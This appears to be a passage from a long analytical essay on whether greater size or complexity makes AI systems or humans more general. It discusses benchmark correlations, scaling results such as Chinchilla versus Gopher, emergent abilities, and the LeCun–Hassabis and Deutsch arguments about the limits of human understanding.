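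Newer studies show the same general pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounts for 90 percent across 19 models and five tests. But the second paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between writing code and answering hard knowledge questions, so the pattern does not hold for every pair of skills.

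Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 tests. Tests from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as tests from the same category (0.79). This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one number per model. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty from the results, so success on a hard test counts for more. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

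Scores on different tests agree partly because the models compared were released years apart. Epoch AI points out that such models differ on almost every task, which raises the correlation between any two tests that cover a long period. The number of factors found also varies from study to study, which the *ADELE technical blog* attributes to changing samples of models and overly narrow sets of tests.

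A deeper problem with treating a common factor as evidence of wide range is that the factor describes only differences between models. If every model failed at some kind of problem, the models would not differ on it, and the factor would look just as strong. A high score therefore shows that a model does better than the others on the kinds of problem tested, and the index could rise only because models solve harder problems of those same kinds.

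The factor also does not explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest dimension accounts for about half the variance, and offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it helps on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

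A second, smaller dimension gives slight support to the contingent view. It separates models that are good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. If one ability governed everything, that effort should have made the models exceptional at mathematics as well. Epoch AI calls this evidence weak, and the dimension is only borderline statistically significant.

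### Smaller models that do better

Chinchilla and its predecessor Gopher are a direct test of whether parameters alone widen a model's range. Gopher has four times as many parameters, but Chinchilla read almost five times as much text, so training took about the same amount of computation. The formula predicts that Chinchilla should have the lower error:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
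| Training data | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Error from too few parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from too little data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, including E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

(Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the published coefficients fit the original data poorly, so these figures illustrate the formula and are not exact.)

The difference means that the typical probability given to the correct token rises only from 13.6 to 14.4 percent. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored about 67.5 percent on a collection of exams in 57 subjects, against 60 percent for Gopher, and did better in 51 of them. Because Chinchilla is the smaller model, this result refutes the degree claim if it says that more components always bring more range. The result does not refute the weaker claim that more parameters help when the data and methods stay the same.

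Newer language models need fewer parameters to reach the same performance. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number it actually has. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The paper found that the highest density among 29 openly available models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model with fewer than 6 billion parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. The paper attributes the trend to better data, algorithms and architecture.

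The trend does not hold for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models could recall and found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If the densing law applied to facts, newer models would also have gained about 15 points a year over older models of the same size, but their gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper accepts that recent models reason better for their size.

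This makes sense in terms of description length. Unrelated facts are like the dice rolls in the first section, because no short program reproduces them, so a model has to store each one. But a method of reasoning can be short and still apply to many problems. The necessity claim is therefore true of recall and much weaker for reasoning. Even for recall, a small model could look facts up in a database, as people do.

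### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Training computation is not a reliable guide to range either. Epoch AI gives the following estimates and index scores, with the uncertainty in each score shown in brackets.

| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 (129.4–139.0) |
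| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 (137.6–144.4) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 (137.0–143.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 (135.3–143.0) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |

On these figures, GPT-5 used less than a fifth of the training computation of GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate "speculative", but DeepSeek-R1 also matched Grok 3 with a hundredth of the computation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh.

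Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further to shape how it answers (post-training). Most used to use about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods that taught models to reason at length let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training computation. Epoch warns that this figure is rough and depends on the test.

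GPT-4.5 scored nearly 12 points above GPT-4, and tmychow finds that it did at least as well as the trend across the Llama models predicts, so it does not show that size had stopped helping. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, but lacked the time and data to apply it to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, and the experiments behind GPT-5 probably used more computation than those behind GPT-4.5. A more general model may therefore have taken more computation to discover, even though it took less to train.

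### Sudden new abilities

If generality appeared at a critical size, a graph of test scores against model size should be flat and then jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects graphs of this kind. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and its appearance can't be predicted from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, failed almost completely at adding three-digit numbers until they reached around 13 billion parameters, when they clearly succeeded.

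Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the examiner gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in the score:

| Chance of getting one digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
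|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

However, partial credit does not help someone who needs the right sum. At a fixed standard of success, the range of problems a model can solve may really grow in jumps, even if its underlying skills improve gradually. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's memory model, too, one more item in memory could make a whole rule learnable.

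Later work shows that some jumps in ability are more than a scoring effect, but that parameter count alone doesn't cause them. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models of different sizes do about equally well on a task once they reach the same prediction error. On some tasks, they do no better than chance until the error falls below a certain level, even when the scoring is smooth. Snell and colleagues found the same year that extra training on a task makes the jump appear in smaller models, which lets researchers predict some jumps in advance. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models from different random starting points and found that models of the same size could split into clear successes and clear failures, and that greater size changed the odds of success gradually.

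None of this supports the threshold claim. The jumps come at different sizes for different tasks. GPT-3 could add at 13 billion parameters, but models failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion. A threshold after which nothing more general is possible would have to appear at the same size in many tasks, and improvements would then have to stop extending to new tasks.

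### Training data at the edge of chaos

Chinchilla showed that the amount of data matters. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked whether the complexity of the data also matters, and whether a model could learn something general from data with no human intelligence in it.

The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on cellular automata like Rule 110. They trained each copy on the output of one rule, starting from random rows of cells, to predict the row one or five steps ahead. They then froze the network and retrained only its input and output layers on four new tasks. Two of the tasks were sets of puzzles. In the easy set, squares changed color in a fixed order, and in the hard set, shapes also moved and rotated. The other two tasks were to predict strong players' chess moves and to find the best moves in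 Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps.

Every rule takes eight bits to write down, so the description length of the data hardly differed between rules. Zhang and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts distinct patterns in the output and so measures how well an ordinary compression program would compress it.

| Task | Measure of success | Correlation with data complexity | Share of variation it accounts for |
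|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 54% |
| Hard puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 15% |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 40% |

The effect is large for the easy puzzles and modest for the hard ones and chess. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best data lies between order and randomness. Rules with intricate but structured output did best on chess, while some chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did badly on chess and the hard puzzles. But the correlations measure a general rise in performance, and the paper reports no statistical test of the drop in performance among chaotic rules.

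The models trained on more complex output also gave more attention to earlier rows, although the latest row alone determines the next one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this use of earlier rows is what carries over to other tasks. When they shuffled the order of the rows, the models learned the easy puzzles much more slowly.

The paper on the new experiment cites earlier research as showing that automata at the edge of chaos are better at complex tasks. But one of the studies it cites, *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993), repeated an experiment in which simulated evolution had seemed to favor such automata, and did not get the same results. For the class of tasks it studied, a rule's closeness to the edge of chaos had no correlation with its ability. This doesn't contradict the new experiment, which tested what a network learns from a rule's output,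 but it removes some of the support for a general law.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Four narrow tasks cannot establish that exposure to complex data is enough, especially since the networks needed further training for each task. The experiment does show that models with the same design and number of parameters can differ because of their data alone.

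### Whether growth will make performance fall

*Over the Edge of Chaos?* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems could become so complex that they start to perform erratically. If so, generality would rise with complexity only up to a point and might then decline.

Their evidence is a computer simulation with no language models in it. An imaginary system has a score between 0 and 1 on each of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tests, and the average score stands for its complexity. Under the simulation's rules, scores tend to rise steadily until the average reaches 0.8, then go up and down at random. The researchers say they chose 0.8 arbitrarily, to trigger the instability. They built a detector to detect the change within ten steps, and with 20 tests it succeeded in about 95 percent of new simulations.

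The simulation shows that the detector can find a change that the programmers put there, but it gives no evidence that real systems change in this way. It also uses test scores to measure complexity, so it can't show what happens when parameters, description length or computation increase. Susnjak and colleagues think language models are more likely to level off than to become unstable.

Real scores have not collapsed in this way. GPT-5 scored 86 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 91 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. By late 2026 the best scores on these sets were 97 and 100 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. GPT-5 had dropped to 71st of 242 models on the index, and the best model scored 173. A limit could still exist at some greater size, but the simulation gives no reason to expect one.

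### Separating size, data, method and time

Researchers can separate some of the causes. Size matters when design and methods stay roughly constant, as in the Llama family, and it matters most for recalling facts. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows that adding data can help more than adding parameters for the same computation. The automata experiment isolates the effect of the kind of data.

The effects of training method and time spent reasoning are harder to separate. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further in reasoning, which took only about 6 percent more computation and raised the index score by almost 7 points. But R1 also writes much longer answers, so the gain reflects both better training and more time spent reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) provides a rare measurement of how extra computation affects a fixed model. The o1 model solved 74 percent of the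 problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt each, and 83 percent when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. With 1,000 attempts and a second program to pick the best, it reached 93 percent. Extra computation raised capability, but the test covered only one kind of problem.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. Reasoning models may not account for all of the faster pace, because Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before they came out.

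Small models also owe some of their ability to large ones. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, and DeepSeek found that this worked better for one 32-billion-parameter model than giving it reasoning training directly. If the large model's computation counts too, the small model is a less clear exception to the degree claim. Outsiders cannot calculate this total for the leading models of 2026, and Epoch's table has no estimate of training computation for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5.

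The index does not include a human level, so these trends don't show at what size a model becomes more general than a person. Language models also learn much less efficiently than people do. Chinchilla was trained on around 10,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of 13.

How long people keep a lead depends largely on whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right. If the contingent one is right, and developers must pay for each new ability, people will stay ahead at problems that nobody has trained a machine to solve, until someone finds it worthwhile to train one. If the deep one is right, and a single ability lies behind all the scores, models should improve even at problems that no developer had in mind. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual task that has not leaked into the training data. But outsiders don't know what is in that data, so they can't be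 sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

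## The LeCun–Hassabis exchange: whether humans are general at all

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He rejected the assumption, made by anyone who asks whether machines will become more general than people, that people are general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect."

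### What the two men said

LeCun objected that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialized. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his main example, chess. A strong player has to search a huge tree of possible moves, and human brains have too little memory and work too slowly for that. LeCun thinks people feel general only because they never notice the problems they cannot grasp. "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," he said, as quoted by Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*

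Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains the most complex phenomena known and "extremely general", though he did not say which measure of complexity he meant. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that in theory a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, such as language models) as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

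Chess is a weak example for LeCun. As Sullivan notes, many researchers reply that people can be generalists without being the best at everything. A decathlete who loses the 100 meters to a sprinter is still the more general athlete. Losing to a chess program shows that people are worse at one kind of problem, but it is little evidence of how many kinds they can solve.

### Running any program and learning anything

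Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines also has a weakness, because even very simple machines are computationally universal. Hassabis himself does not treat universality as enough for general intelligence. In December 2025 he counted foundation models as approximate Turing machines, but in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he had said AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

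Hassabis also moved from claiming that a system can run any program to claiming that it can learn anything computable, which is a much stronger claim. Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so no program that learns only from examples can learn everything computable.

Hassabis's claim is true if the data may include instructions. A teacher could write out the steps for any computable task, and a person with enough paper and patience could follow them. But then the teacher has solved the problem and the person is only carrying out the solution. (David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Hassabis, that nothing is beyond human understanding.)

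Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They add that Turing-completeness would make little difference, because people have finite time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

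### Counting what a brain could compute

The claim about a tiny share rests on a calculation that LeCun had used since at least 2019, when he explained it in an interview transcribed in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. If each fiber is either active or inactive at a given moment, then recognizing a cat, for example, amounts to answering yes or no to every possible pattern of active fibers. A complete list of such answers is a Boolean function.

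With n fibers there are 2^n patterns. Each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) functions:

| Fibers | Possible patterns | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The interview transcript gives the number of functions for a million fibers as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which makes LeCun's case far stronger.

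LeCun's figure for the brain is about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or a hundred trillion synapses at 32 bits each. Those bits have 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible settings. If each setting produces one function, all possible human brains together can realize at most that many functions. The estimate is probably too low, because 32 bits for a synapse's strength don't record which neurons it connects. Identifying the receiving neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 more bits per synapse, which roughly doubles the total number of bits.

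Doubling it hardly matters, however. To cover every function of n fibers, a system needs at least 2^n bits, one for the answer to each pattern. A brain of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits therefore runs out after 51 fibers, and larger systems do not get much further:

| System | Bits | Most fibers for which it could cover every function |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's estimate for a brain | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 51 |
| The same brain with its wiring included | 6.9 × 10¹⁵ | 52 |
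| A brain a million times larger | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 71 |
| One bit for each atom in the observable universe | About 10⁸⁰ | 265 |

Making a system a million times as complex, whether in components or in description length, adds only 20 fibers out of a million. Each added bit can double the number of functions, so the degree claim is technically true here, but the share covered stays too close to zero for the increase to matter in practice. By this standard, mice, people and any future machine are equally narrow. If this standard is right, complexity never brings generality, and the argument that more complex machines will overtake people fails at its first premise.

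### Whether every function is a problem

This is a poor standard, because almost none of the functions it counts is a problem anyone could pose. For a million fibers, a function's full list of answers has about 10^301,030 entries, and fewer than one function in 10²⁹ has a description even 100 bits shorter than that list. The rest have no pattern to discover. Nobody could write such a function down, let alone check whether a solver had got it right.

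The count also treats two functions as different tasks if they disagree only about patterns that no one will ever see. At ten images a second for sixteen hours a day, a person sees about 17 billion images in 80 years. Storing a yes-or-no answer for each takes 17 billion bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure for the brain. So the count does not rule out a brain that could fit any set of yes-or-no answers to all the images its owner sees. No real person could memorize 17 billion arbitrary answers, but that limit comes from how brains learn and store things, which the calculation leaves out.

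LeCun has a reply to the charge that these functions are mere noise. In the 2019 interview he compared them to heat. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and treat the motion of each molecule as random, yet that motion might have a strong structure that people are not built to perceive. This could well be true of particular things, but it cannot be true of most functions. A mind with a different idea of what is simple would still have only a limited number of short descriptions, so nearly all functions would look random to it as well. LeCun accepts this in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by James Manyika of Google, where he says that almost everything is random on any measure of complexity.

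### Blind spots with a pattern in them

LeCun makes a much better argument in the same 2019 interview. He imagines a surgeon who cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibers in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from points that are close together in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbors. LeCun is therefore sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

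This problem has plenty of structure. The scrambled order takes about 18.5 million bits to write down, about the size of a photograph file. A program could work out the order from enough images, because neighboring points tend to have similar brightness. Nobody has done the experiment, but if LeCun is right about the child, people can't learn something that a fairly simple machine could.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, lists other tasks that programs can do and unaided people apparently cannot, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing, or telling a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina. He also quotes François Chollet's example that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest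 remaining point. The two tasks take equally few words to state, so the difference must come from what human brains are adapted to.

These examples show that some gaps are real, which the calculation with 2^(2^1,000,000) functions could not. They do not show how large the gaps are as a share of all problems with a pattern, and nobody knows how to count those problems.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

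Both men also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in their best-known form in 1997. In the version for learning, if every possible function is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on unseen inputs.

A case with two inputs, a and b, is small enough to check by hand. Each input has the label 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. A learner sees the label of a and has to guess the label of b. It can do this in only four ways, apart from choosing among them at random:

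| Label of a | Label of b | Guess the same as a | Guess the opposite of a | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Number right | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every learner guesses b's label correctly for two of the four functions. Whichever label a has, two functions fit it, and they give b different labels, so any guess is right for exactly one of them. The same proof works for any number of inputs, because for every function that fits the data and gives 0 for an unseen input, there is another that is identical except that it gives 1 there.

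The result depends on the four functions being equally likely. Suppose instead that the labels usually match, so that the first and last rows each have a probability of 40 percent and the middle rows 10 percent each. The learner that guesses "the same" is then right 80 percent of the time, the one that guesses "the opposite" only 20 percent, and the other two still 50 percent. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet likewise argues that the tasks that matter in our universe are not an even sample of all possible tasks. Yampolskiy also cites work by Lin, Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that physics favors unusually simple patterns and that neural networks succeed partly for this reason.

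LeCun concludes from the theorem that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so a completely general intelligence is impossible. Hassabis concludes only that a finite system must be fitted to the kind of world it learns from. These conclusions are compatible, because a system fitted to our world could still solve a very wide range of the problems that arise there. The theorem also can't be used to rank people against machines, since every learner has the same average performance under it.

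Two attempts to draw further conclusions from the theorem fail. Yampolskiy thinks an AI system could escape it by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But a program that chooses is itself a learner, so the theorem applies to it too. In the example, a program that looks at the label of a and picks one of the four rules still has a fixed guess for each label, so it scores two out of four like the rest.

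Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument, because the theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own energy, but skills often overlap. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete.

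### What follows if people are not general

People who deny that humans are general draw different conclusions about machines. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the idea of a superhuman AI, one "smarter than humans", has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that does not make it smarter than a person. Kelly places human intelligence in a corner of the space of possible minds. He also says that researchers cannot measure whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747.

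Comparison can still be meaningful across many dimensions, since one system could match or beat another on all of them. Kelly doubts that any machine will match or beat people on every dimension. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot match specialists. But trade-offs apply only at a given level of resources and technology. A current phone calculates faster than the first pocket calculators and takes better pictures than the first digital cameras. Kelly's remark about the cucumber is fairer, since the answer may depend on how complexity is measured.

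Yampolskiy draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes human-level AI from general AI, which many writers treat as the same target. A human-level machine might fail to multiply 317 by 913, because most people would. A general machine could learn anything any other agent can learn, and he considers it no different from a superintelligence. The step from human-level to general AI would then be much bigger than people assume.

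The distinction is useful, but Legg's proof means that no computable machine could be general in Yampolskiy's sense. This remains true even though Yampolskiy limits the definition to what agents can learn efficiently, because the same argument applies to learners with limited time. LeCun, who agrees with Yampolskiy about humans, is right that complete generality is impossible for machines too.

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues propose dropping the word "general" and aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. In their view, a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and the popular definitions of general intelligence all fail at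 least one of these tests.

The last of them is a problem for their own definition, which covers only tasks that have "utility". They leave that term undefined, so nobody can say which tasks outside the human range count. Speed is also ambiguous. A machine that plays millions of practice games overnight learns quickly by the clock, but a person who learns the same game from fifty tries learns more efficiently.

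The proposal also sets a higher standard than it appears to, because a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do, and learn other useful things besides, would have a wider range than people have. Even if it consisted of many specialized parts and did not hold all these skills at once, it would be more general than a human in the sense that matters for the argument about complexity.

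### Which disagreements are verbal

Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "general". LeCun uses it for a system that could solve every possible problem, and Hassabis for one that can learn to solve a very wide range of the problems the world contains. Nobody thinks people are general in LeCun's sense. LeCun told Manyika he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, a comparison that would be pointless if all minds were equally narrow. According to Fortune, both men said at Davos that the language models of the time were not the path to human-level intelligence.

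Later in 2026, LeCun described real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Many people would call that ability general intelligence.

The factual disagreement is about why humans have blind spots. Hassabis's picture suggests that people fail only because they lack time and memory, in which case better machines will mostly solve the same kinds of problem sooner. LeCun believes that brains have built-in assumptions that stop them from learning some patterns at all. If he is right, machines with other assumptions could solve kinds of problem that people cannot. The retina photographs support LeCun's view, because generations of eye doctors studied retinas without learning to tell from them whether a patient smoked. A defender of Hassabis can answer that people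 wrote the program that does this and could, in principle, work through its steps by hand.

Another factual question is whether one broad system can match specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry would beat the best specialist at either. If they are right, a large collection of specialized machines may become more general than people before any single system does, much as humanity's range comes from many specialized people.

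## Deutsch's argument that nothing is beyond human understanding

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim for people than Hassabis does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. Future machines may think faster and remember more, but in his view they will never grasp an idea that people could not. If he is right, the threshold claim is true and humans have already crossed it. The degree claim is then false for the ability he cares about most, explaining how the world works.

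### The premises

Deutsch develops the argument in the book, in his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in a shorter version, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019). It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain at work, if it has enough time and memory.
2. The ability to create explanations arrives in a single jump. A system either lacks it or can in principle reach every explanation.
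3. People have this ability.
4. People can add speed and memory from outside, with anything from pencil and paper to computers.
5. Therefore no machine could understand something that people in principle could not.

The premise about simulation has the best support. Deutsch told the investor Naval in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that he had proved it, assuming quantum theory is true. The premise rules out minds with hardware that nothing else could replace. Suppose a person lacked the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch* (2022) that such a part only turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job.

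Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything, not that they can calculate or predict everything. He says that if a law of physics contained a function that no program can evaluate, people could not make some predictions, but they could still write the law down and study the function's properties. Legg's proof that every predictor fails on some sequence therefore doesn't refute him.

### From running programs to creating explanations

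In the 2019 essay, Deutsch infers directly from the universality of computers that human brains can think anything a generally intelligent machine can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". By the same reasoning, the chip in a washing machine could think anything a physicist can, given enough memory. This inference is flawed because a universal computer still needs someone to supply the program.

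Deutsch accepts that an ape's brain is also universal hardware. He guesses that altering an ape's neurons could transfer a human mind's program into its brain. Universal hardware therefore can't explain why people understand physics and apes do not.

The argument depends instead on the premise about a jump, which is about software. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by the AI company Sana, Deutsch says that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equal as hardware and differ only in their programs. The human program creates explanations by guessing, looking for faults in the guess and guessing again, a process the philosopher Karl Popper called conjecture and criticism.

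Deutsch contrasts human thought with evolution. Evolution could produce a pterodactyl's wing only through a series of small changes, each of which left an animal able to survive. It cannot produce a defense against asteroids, because they hit only once every few million years and so put no steady pressure on genes. An engineer can propose a new tail for an airplane in one sentence, and a colleague can find a flaw in it without anyone building the intermediate planes. Deutsch told Naval that being universal means "We can get to any idea."

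The example shows that explanation can cross gaps that evolution cannot. It does not show that explanation can cross every gap.

### Whether the ability comes in degrees

Deutsch's book supports the idea of a jump with examples such as numerals. Some ways of writing numbers run out of symbols, but a small change in the rules, making a digit's value depend on its position, lets ten digits express any whole number. This unlimited range covers only whole numbers. No finite string of digits equals exactly one third, even with a decimal point.

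Turing could say what a universal computer can compute because he had defined computation, but nobody has a comparable definition of explanation. Deutsch says that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of it, and in the book he only "tentatively" assumes that the ability to explain has no separate levels. This is consistent with his belief that all knowledge is conjecture, but it leaves the central premise of his argument as a guess.

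Patel suggested that animals have a limited form of the ability. For example, a cat may work out that it can open a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with branches and undergrowth, which also happens to work on door handles. He may be right about cats, but one could explain almost any animal's success this way, so it is unclear what evidence would persuade him that an animal has a limited form of the ability.

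Prehistory does not settle the question either. Deutsch counts *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals as explainers because he thinks nobody could have made their tools without understanding them. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) infers that Neanderthals had more specialized minds and lacked our general ability to learn, because their technology stayed almost the same for 100,000 years even though their brains were about 10 percent larger than ours. Both men believe in a jump, but they place it at different points in our ancestry.

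Deutsch also has to explain why his early explainers invented so little for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that their societies trained children to conform so thoroughly that adults could no longer consider a new idea. If so, a being can be able in principle to understand anything and still make almost no use of that ability.

Differences between living people raise a similar problem. Patel pointed out that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, where people have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether people in this group could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, if they acquired the culture that goes with it. He thinks defective hardware cannot explain such low scores in so large a group.

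Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might be responding to some unidentified trait in the children. An unidentified trait is a poor explanation by the standard Deutsch applies to other people's theories. Still, the correlation doesn't refute his argument, because people who learn at very different speeds might be able to understand the same things given unlimited time.

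### Concepts that a mind may be unable to form

The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. Anyone who claims that people lack something else has to say what it is and why nothing could supply it. Turing met this standard when he proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Deutsch compares believing in a realm closed to humans without such an explanation to believing that only gods can reach the top of Mount Olympus.

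The philosopher Colin McGinn does offer an explanation. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to that property. His main example is whatever links the brain to consciousness. Introspection shows us our experiences but not our brains, and perception shows us brains but not experiences. McGinn argues that reasoning from what we perceive doesn't lead us to the link either, because we introduce only the concepts we need to explain what we perceive. He thinks the link is natural and that a mind built differently might understand it, so the comparison with Olympus doesn't fit his view.

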